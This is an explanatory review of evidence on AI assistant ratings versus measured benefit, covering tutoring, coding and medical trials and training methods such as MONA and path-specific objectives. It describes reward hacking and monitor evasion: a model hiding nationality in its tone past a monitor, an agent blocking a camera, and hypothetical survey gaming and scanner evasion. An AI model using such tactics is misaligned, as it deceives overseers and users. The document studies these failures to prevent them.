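| Novice | 4.15 | 0.12 |
| Intermediate | 5.26 | 0.10 |
| Advanced | 6.05 | 0.04 |

Prior knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the correlation was also negative within each level (−0.21 for novices, −0.36 for intermediate students and −0.06 for advanced ones). But only the intermediate result, from 35 people, was statistically significant. The tests were also noisy. A lucky score on the first test makes a student's gain look smaller, and if it also puts the student in a good mood, the luck alone could produce a negative correlation.

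A developer choosing between assistants needs to know something else, which is whether the one that gets higher ratings also teaches more. The correlation across people can point the wrong way, as in this invented example:

| | Rating of assistant A | Gain with A | Rating of assistant B | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Advanced students | 7 | 0.02 | 9 | 0.06 |

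Across these four averages, ρ is −0.6. Yet both groups prefer B and learn more from it, so training on ratings would correctly favour B. The opposite happened in the deposit example, where approval correlated positively with success across people but the more popular answer led to worse results.

A correlation between ratings and gains can therefore show that a student's rating is a poor guide to how much that student learned, but not that the assistant caused the gain or that training for higher ratings would reduce learning. To test the effect of such training, researchers would have to assign assistants to students at random and compare each assistant's average rating with its students' average gain. Even then, the relationship might change once developers trained an assistant to raise its ratings, as it did for the shopping chatbots.

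### Comparing tutors with no tutoring

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,383 people that included an untutored group, which Lee and colleagues did not have. Participants took a practice version of the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, and spent five minutes reviewing their mistakes. Each then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching videos unrelated to the exam, before taking another test without help.

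After adjustment for starting scores, people with AI tutors gained about 6 percentage points more than the control group, or roughly one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. People with human tutors gained about 7 points more than the control group. The control group improved by nearly 8 points, perhaps from taking the first test and reviewing its answers. Without that group, the company running the tutors might have claimed a gain of about 14 points, more than twice the effect of the tutoring.

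Comparing the AI tutors with irrelevant videos favours the tutors, because someone preparing for the GRE without a tutor would probably do practice questions. Northcutt and colleagues found that an hour of AI tutoring beats an hour of these videos, but they had no group that spent the hour practising alone, so their result doesn't show how much the conversation adds to practice.

Students also rated the conversation's helpfulness from 1 to 5 before they took the second test. Northcutt and colleagues report how gains relate to cost, reply time and the number of messages students sent, but give no correlation between helpfulness ratings and gains. They have released the data, so others could calculate one. Comparing the tutors' averages might not reveal much, because the 12 AI tutors in the combined comparison had average gains between about 12 and 16 points, and the differences could be due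 to chance (p = 0.755).

Expert tutors' preferences were much clearer than the differences in gains. They compared lesson plans without knowing which AI had written them, and tended to favour plans from Anthropic's Opus models. One version of Opus had the highest average gain of the 12 AI tutors, but another had one of the lowest. The experts may still have been right, since the gains were so hard to tell apart. But the result shows how easily a developer can collect confident judgements about teaching without learning which assistant teaches best.

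### Ratings that missed an improvement

Students' approval can also stay the same when they learn more. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design AI tools for their own courses, including tutors that asked questions before giving answers and role-play with simulated clients. The trial covered about 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get their tools immediately or after a term's wait.

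The researchers compared changes in scores only on exams that students sat without AI. The tools raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and 0.32 when each student counted equally. The smaller figure would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The estimates are imprecise, and the true class-level effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.51.

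Course evaluations didn't improve. The estimated effect was about −0.1 standard deviations and could easily be zero. A university that judged the tools by these evaluations alone would have missed a useful gain in learning. But when Li and colleagues asked students directly about the AI tools, 16 times as many said the tools had improved their experience as said the tools had made it worse. These answers are consistent with the exam results, although only about 41% of the students in the classes with AI replied and the question had no comparison group.

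The waiting classes, which served as the baseline, didn't have the instructor's AI tools, though their students could presumably still use a chatbot at home. This comparison is sensible for a university deciding whether to fund such tools, but it doesn't measure the overall effect of AI on students.

### When the assistant is taken away

Both of these teaching trials tested students without the assistant, and removing it can reverse a result. In a 2025 high school maths trial by Bastani and co-authors, cited by Northcutt and colleagues, students who had AI help without safeguards did better on practice problems but worse afterwards, when they had to work alone. If they had rated the assistant during practice, they would have done so while it was still helping them. The student in the earlier example who got full solutions had the same problem.

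Using AI doesn't always reduce skill. Northcutt and colleagues also cite an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which scores on a knowledge test improved after people had studied and written with AI. Li and colleagues think it helped that most of their instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer. Their trial was too small to compare designs, so this explanation is plausible but untested. A developer might find it hard to learn from ratings whether this approach helps, since some students will prefer being given an answer to working for it.

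Ratings may work better when students can check the help immediately. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming course at Berkeley in which an AI tutor gave students feedback whenever their code failed a test. Students were more likely to call the feedback helpful if they had used it in their next attempt. Whether they used it predicted their ratings better than how well the feedback followed teaching guidelines.

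Some of this agreement comes from the wording of the scale, because the top rating meant "helpful, all fixed". Students had rated only about 38% of the submissions in the sample, and the course had no comparison group without a tutor. Niousha and colleagues don't claim that the ratings measure learning, and a student who fixes a bug may still not understand it. But the immediate goal was often to fix the bug, and the ratings seem to have been informative about that.

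### Programmers who thought they were faster

At work, people often judge an assistant by how much time it saves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested such judgements in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, so the baseline was the same programmers working without it.

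Bowley (2026) reports in *METR's developer productivity research* that the programmers were 19% slower with AI but thought it had made them faster. If their employers had asked whether the tools saved time, the programmers would have wrongly said yes.

METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the claim that AI slows programmers down. That was sensible, because in a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect and even a small slowdown.

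The true saving was probably larger. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), some programmers refused to take part, or left out tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work. Suppose AI cuts the time for half of all tasks by 40% and makes no difference to the rest. If programmers leave out the tasks it helps with, the trial will find no saving, although the average saving across all tasks is 20%. Approval can therefore make benefit harder to measure, since people who value an assistant may not agree to work without it. Many programmers now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures how much they get done.

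Programmers seem able to pick out tasks where AI helps more, even if they misjudge how much time it saves. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the follow-up data using predictions that programmers had made before random assignment determined whether they could use AI. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks where they expected AI to save substantial time, compared with 6% overall. This is a rough estimate, and METR considers the underlying data unreliable.

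### Self-reports at work

Surveys give much larger figures. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work with AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI. Respondents' retrospective estimate for March 2025 was 1.3 times, yet METR's trial found a slowdown with tools from around that time. The two groups did different work, and value isn't the same as speed, so the figures don't strictly conflict. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

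A survey might find that scientists think AI saves them five hours a week on average. With no control group, each scientist has to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI, which is the kind of judgement the programmers in METR's trial got wrong. The estimate may still be right, but the survey provides no way to check it.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at a large machine learning conference in which users' opinions agreed with an independent measure. The researchers randomly assigned some reviewers of submitted papers to a policy that banned language models. Others could use them to understand papers and polish their writing. In a survey afterwards, reviewers who had used a model generally said that it saved time and improved their reviews.

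The conference's area chairs, who oversee reviewers, also rated reviews under the permissive policy 0.08 points higher on a five-point range, partly because those reviews were longer. Paper scores and final decisions hardly changed. The comparison understates the effect of using a model, because 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using one, against 91.5% under the permissive policy. Dividing 0.08 by the difference of 69 percentage points, as with the invitation to use an assistant, gives about 0.12 points for each reviewer whose behaviour the policy changed. This estimate is rough because the survey was voluntary, but the benefit still looks small.

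### Medical decisions

Health advice is harder for users to judge, since they may not know which symptoms matter. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 people read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, for example whether to see a GP or go to hospital. A randomly chosen group used a chatbot, while the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or their own judgement.

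People with a chatbot made no better decisions than people using search engines. The announcement's headline overstates this result by calling chatbots "less helpful than search engines". The comparison is useful to somebody deciding whether to consult a chatbot or look up their symptoms. It doesn't show how chatbots compare with a doctor, or how much they help people who have no other source of information.

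The same models did well on medical tests that involved no human users. In the trial, people often didn't know what information to give them, and the models' answers could change a lot with small differences in wording. Many answers mixed good and bad advice, and users couldn't tell which was which. A rater who saw only a well-written reply might approve of it without realising that the user had left out an important symptom. The announcement gives no user ratings, so we can't tell from it whether people noticed how little the models had helped. Participants were also judging fictional cases, and might have given more detail about their own symptoms.

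### Ratings and outcomes side by side

| Study | What users thought | Outcome | Baseline | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Advice felt no more valuable than in the control group | No lasting difference in well-being | A chatbot conversation about hobbies | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Some people rated the tutors higher than others did | Those people tended to gain less | Each person's earlier test, with no untutored group | Opposite directions across people |
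| Northcutt and colleagues | Helpfulness rated from 1 to 5 | About 6 points more than the control group | Unrelated videos | Unknown, as no correlation reported |
| Li and colleagues | Course evaluations unchanged | Exam scores 0.26–0.32 standard deviations higher | Classes that got the AI tools a term later | Evaluations missed a benefit |
| Niousha and colleagues | Feedback rated helpful more often when used | Feedback used in the next attempt | None without a tutor | Agree, partly because of the scale |
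| METR, 2025 trial | Programmers thought AI made them faster | 19% slower | The same programmers without AI | Users thought a loss was a gain |
| TFD, on METR's later data | Programmers expected AI to help more on some tasks | 12% speedup on those tasks, 6% overall | Tasks done without AI | Agree on direction |
| Kim and colleagues | Users reported better, faster reviews | Quality ratings 0.08 points higher | A ban that some reviewers broke | Agree, but the benefit was small |
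| Bean and colleagues | No ratings reported | No better medical decisions | Search engines or people's own judgement | Unknown |

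## Should assistants be rewarded for measured benefit?

The case for rewarding an assistant for benefit instead of approval rests on four claims:

1. People sometimes approve of answers that don't help them.
2. Training a model on approval makes this happen more often.
3. Developers can measure benefit well enough to train on it.
4. Rewarding benefit doesn't give a model an incentive to do something worse.

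Good evidence shows that approval and benefit can diverge. The shopping chatbots also show that training on approval can widen the gap, although only in an artificial market where lying was rewarded. If training never widened the gap, a developer might reasonably keep using approval as a signal, since it is easy to collect and only slightly wrong. The claims about measurement and incentives are harder to defend.

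### Measuring benefit for every answer

A developer who only wants to know whether an assistant helps can average results over thousands of people. But training requires a score for each answer, and a prompt from ordinary use may never come up again in the same words.

In the deposit example this wouldn't matter much, because the two answers have very different effects. About 95 tenants per answer would give a developer an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 40% and 60%. About 85 side-by-side comparisons would be enough to detect that 65% of people prefer answer A. But most pairs of answers probably differ far less in their effects, because many other things also affect what happens to someone. If two answers led to success rates of 49% and 51%, the developer would need nearly 10,000 tenants for each, even though raters could still clearly prefer one of them.

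Outcomes, such as whether a landlord returns a deposit, also arrive much more slowly than a language model in training writes answers. The developer would therefore have to fit a reward model to past outcomes and train on its predictions, which can be wrong in the same ways as predictions of approval. Suppose tenants who got longer lists of documents did better in the past, but only because people with strong cases had more documents to send. Training could then make the lists longer and longer without helping tenants.

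The claim about measurement seems true for code that a program can test, and roughly true for deposits and exams. It looks false for advice about a break-up, where people disagree about what to measure and one conversation may have little effect on whatever they choose.

### Earning credit for benefit that isn't there

A model rewarded for a later outcome could raise its score by affecting how the developer measures that outcome. Suppose the developer surveys tenants a month later:

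| | Tenants who succeed | Winners who reply | Losers who reply | Success among replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer B | 60% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Better advice than B | 70% | 50% | 25% | 82% |
| Answer B, plus a line that puts losers off replying | 60% | 50% | 10% | 88% |

The extra line could sound as harmless as "if this fails, put it behind you and move on". It doesn't help anyone get a deposit back, but it raises the score more than better advice does.

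The model could also persuade users to choose an easier goal. If 60% of tenants can recover a $1,000 deposit and 90% can recover half of it, persuading tenants to ask for half raises the success rate by 30 percentage points but lowers the average recovery from $600 to $450. Recording the goal before the assistant replies would prevent this, and bank records would be harder to influence than a survey.

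Even a perfect record of which deposits were recovered omits other effects. An assistant that can email the landlord might recover the $1,000 deposit by offering to drop the tenant's $3,000 claim for repairs. Over many conversations, a model could also make people easier to satisfy, or raise its measured uplift by making them less able to manage without it.

Rewarding approval also creates bad incentives, as the GPT-4o update showed, but a thumbs-up mostly rewards what a person can see in the conversation. An outcome reward covers anything that happens over the following weeks, including better help but also plans that neither the user nor the developer would notice.

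### Approval from someone who has thought about it

Some AI safety researchers would keep outcomes out of the reward for this reason. Paul Christiano, the first author of the backflip study, proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. According to Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, such an agent chooses the action with the highest value of:

V(action) = how good the operator would judge the action to be, after reflection

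A goal-directed agent looks for the action with the best result under some formula. If the formula counts deposits but not repair claims, the agent will give up a repair claim to gain a deposit. An approval-directed agent would do so only if the operator, after thinking about it, would consider it a good move.

This caution can rule out good actions. An approval-directed chess player makes moves that its overseer thinks are good, so it would pass over a brilliant move that the overseer didn't understand. Christiano accepts this limit partly because he expects errors to be milder. If an overseer rates actions carelessly, he expects the agent to be careless too, but not to work against its user.

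He has in mind the approval of an overseer with a few hours to think, who could find out that documents work better than threats and would then approve of answer B. A thumbs-up is very different, because the tenant judges answer A right after reading it and may know nothing about deposit disputes.

People who favour rewarding benefit and people who favour approval-directed agents may therefore want the same answer. They disagree about whether the reward should depend on what happened to this tenant or on what an informed person expected to happen.

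### MONA: planning only as far as the overseer can follow

In January 2025, a team at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines "myopic optimisation" with "non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early step looks harmless but sets up a high score later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA gives a step credit only for:

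immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A rater checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough:

| Tests the model writes | Rater's score for the tests | Score for passing them | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
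|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Correct but very easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training rewards the model for making its own test easy. MONA removes that reward, even though the rater never notices what the model did.

These scores are invented, but Farquhar and colleagues ran the experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned higher rewards than MONA, but the resulting programs did badly on thorough, withheld tests, and the MONA programs did better.

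In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based only on the rewrite. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher who had $355 a year left after expenses as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but an otherwise identical English teacher as having "very little disposable income". The monitor caught almost none of this. Changing only the nationality on the applications made the decisions of the ordinarily trained model much worse, but not those of the MONA model.

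They also built a small grid world in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The game ended once a camera detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the job well, but even with a lot of noise, it could still do so without cheating at some planning distance.

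In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the reward on an outcome instead of the overseer's estimate. A second model, which they didn't train, made a decision from each rewrite, and they rewarded the first model for the quality of that decision. The first model still optimised only one step ahead, but it went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its rewrites, because this led the second model to make decisions that scored well.

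Farquhar and colleagues see this as a reason to avoid hindsight ratings like those used for the shopping chatbots. A user can take the second model's role by carrying out a plan that an assistant has nudged them towards. The chatbot that concealed the cheaper dishwasher did something like this. Still, hindsight ratings worked much better than immediate ones in the shopping study, and a short sales conversation leaves little room for elaborate plans. The objection is stronger for agents that work on a task for days.

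MONA doesn't justify using thumbs-up ratings as rewards either. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't fix sycophancy, because flattery wins approval in a single step, and a MONA agent still gains by persuading its overseer that a bad step is a good one. They did not recommend it for early-2025 systems, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. They also deliberately built the loopholes into their tasks, so the experiments don't show how often models find such loopholes in ordinary training.

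### Removing the incentive to change what people want

A developer could instead keep rewarding outcomes but give no credit for those that come from changing the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to do this with a causal influence diagram. The diagram contains a system's decision, its reward and the variables between them, with an arrow wherever one affects another. A system can have an incentive to control anything on a path of arrows from its decision to its reward.

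Take a news feed that earns a reward for every click over two days:

today's article → click today

today's article → tomorrow's preferences → click tomorrow

The feed can get clicks today by showing people what they already like, and tomorrow by changing what they like. A path-specific objective removes the credit for clicks gained by changing preferences. It calculates tomorrow's clicks as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under some default, such as staying the same.

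Suppose a user clicks on 50% of the gardening articles he sees and 40% of the angry political ones, but seeing a political article today would raise his click rate on political articles to 80% tomorrow. Tomorrow the feed will show whichever kind he is more likely to click on.

| Article today | Expected clicks today | Tomorrow, as he would really be | Total | Tomorrow, with today's preferences | Total |
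|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Angry politics | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An ordinary objective favours angry politics, while the path-specific one favours gardening. If the user becomes interested in politics for his own reasons, the feed can still show him politics.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call preferences "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what they ought to be and easy to do harm by trying to change them. They tested three defaults in a simulated feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. None stopped it, because the simulation assumed that people grow fonder of whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed preferences a little. Removing the incentive to manipulate people helps only if the side effects of ordinary service are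 harmless.

The developer also has to choose the default, as with any baseline, and estimate what would have happened under it. When effects unfold over several steps, a randomised trial isn't generally enough, so the developer needs a simulator or further assumptions about how preferences change.

Assistants pose an extra problem, because advice works by changing people's minds. Answer B helps tenants recover deposits by convincing them to send documents, so an objective that held their beliefs fixed would give it no credit. The developer would have to hold tenants' desires fixed while letting their beliefs change. The two are hard to separate, since someone who learns that threats backfire will probably also stop wanting to make them.

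### Practical options

Developers don't have to choose between thumbs-up ratings and a full measure of each person's welfare. The assessments below are rough:

| Option | Cost | Delay | Noise | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey users later | Moderate | Weeks or months | High, as few reply | Affect who replies or how they remember it |
| Get hindsight ratings after simulated consequences | Low | Almost none | Depends on the simulator | Hide options that the rater never sees |
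| Check whether the task succeeded | Low for code, high for most advice | Seconds to months | Low for code | Pass the check without doing the task |
| Predict long-run benefit from early signs | High at first, then low | None once built | Errors that are hard to spot | Raise the early signs alone |
| Train on approval and use benefit only as an audit | High | Months | Low with enough people | Little, if the results stay out of training |
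| Write rules about users' long-term interests | Low | None | Depends on the judge | Write what the judge likes to read |

A check that is quick and hard to fool is probably the best reward available. Even tests of code can be fooled, though. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model can write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns memorised answers. A developer can reduce this by hiding some tests from the model.

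Later surveys are suited to questions where the choice of answer has a large effect. If 3% of tenants reply, getting 95 replies for each of answers A and B requires writing to about 3,200 tenants per answer. That is feasible for a common question, such as one about deposits, but not for every question.

Predictions of long-run benefit depend on surrogate outcomes, which can stop predicting that benefit once a model trains on them. The MONA paper suggests that an overseer could consult a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen, but it warns that good predictors may reward the wrong thing. Traders who noticed the hints about nationality in a loan summary would correctly bet on a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. Traders betting on the tenants' survey might likewise favour the answer that discourages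 those who lose out from replying.

An audit avoids most of these incentives because the model gets no reward for passing it. Training against a check can also make the check useless. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by emailing ransomware. A scanner would catch the malicious code, but an agent trained to avoid the scanner might learn to compress the code and keep sending it. However, an audit can reveal a problem without showing how to fix it, so a developer who only audits gives up some improvement.

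Choosing between models by their audit results is also a mild form of training. Suppose a developer audits 20 equally good versions of a model, and each estimate is typically off by 2 points. The version with the highest estimate will appear about 3.7 points better than average through luck alone, so the developer should audit it again on new people before believing the result.

Written rules are quick and easy to apply, but an AI judge that applies them sees only the text of an answer. The rules become more useful when developers revise them after audits. If a trial found that sending threatening letters made people less likely to get their deposits back, the developer could tell the judge to mark such letters down. For advice that no program can check, revising the rules this way seems a better first step than rewarding outcomes directly. Someone has to understand why one answer worked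 better before changing a rule, and that person would probably object to rewarding a line that discourages people who lost their deposits from replying. This approach would be slower than direct training and would miss improvements that nobody can explain.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for

Both companies say they want to serve users' longer-term interests and not just please them. Anthropic's main statement of this aim is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses to train Claude. The document asks the model to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user" without being paternalistic, and not to flatter people or encourage excessive engagement. It accepts reliance on Claude that the user would endorse on reflection, so Claude needn't teach coding to someone who just wants some code, unless they have said they want to improve their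 own skills.

This resembles the standard of what a person would want if informed, with limits that protect their right to decide. Claude can object to how a user wants a bug fixed, but should then do as the user asks. Askell and colleagues also want people to leave conversations "feeling better off". This criterion is closer to an immediate rating, and users who have just adopted a false belief might well feel better off.

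According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training data, including example conversations and rankings of answers. The constitution's aims therefore affect training through judgements of text, the last option in the table.

OpenAI comes closer to promising a measurement. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, says the company is improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term". OpenAI says it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it doesn't explain how it measures usefulness. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, although people who have become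 dependent on it would return as well.

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) says it aims to maximise users' autonomy where this is safe and feasible. It makes as many rules as possible easy to override, partly to avoid being paternalistic. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

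The same article says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but that its models should not pursue this goal on their own. They should instead follow the Model Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI argues that if a model chose which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, the company would end up adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. This approach is similar in spirit to approval-directed agents, since people decide what would be beneficial and the model does what they have authorised.

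Neither company claims that its models always behave as intended. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the GPT-4o update as an example of the gap between OpenAI's written rules and its models' behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests that *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as a way to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time. Because the tests use sample prompts, they can show whether a model breaks the rules by flattering people, but not whether people who took its advice got their deposits back.
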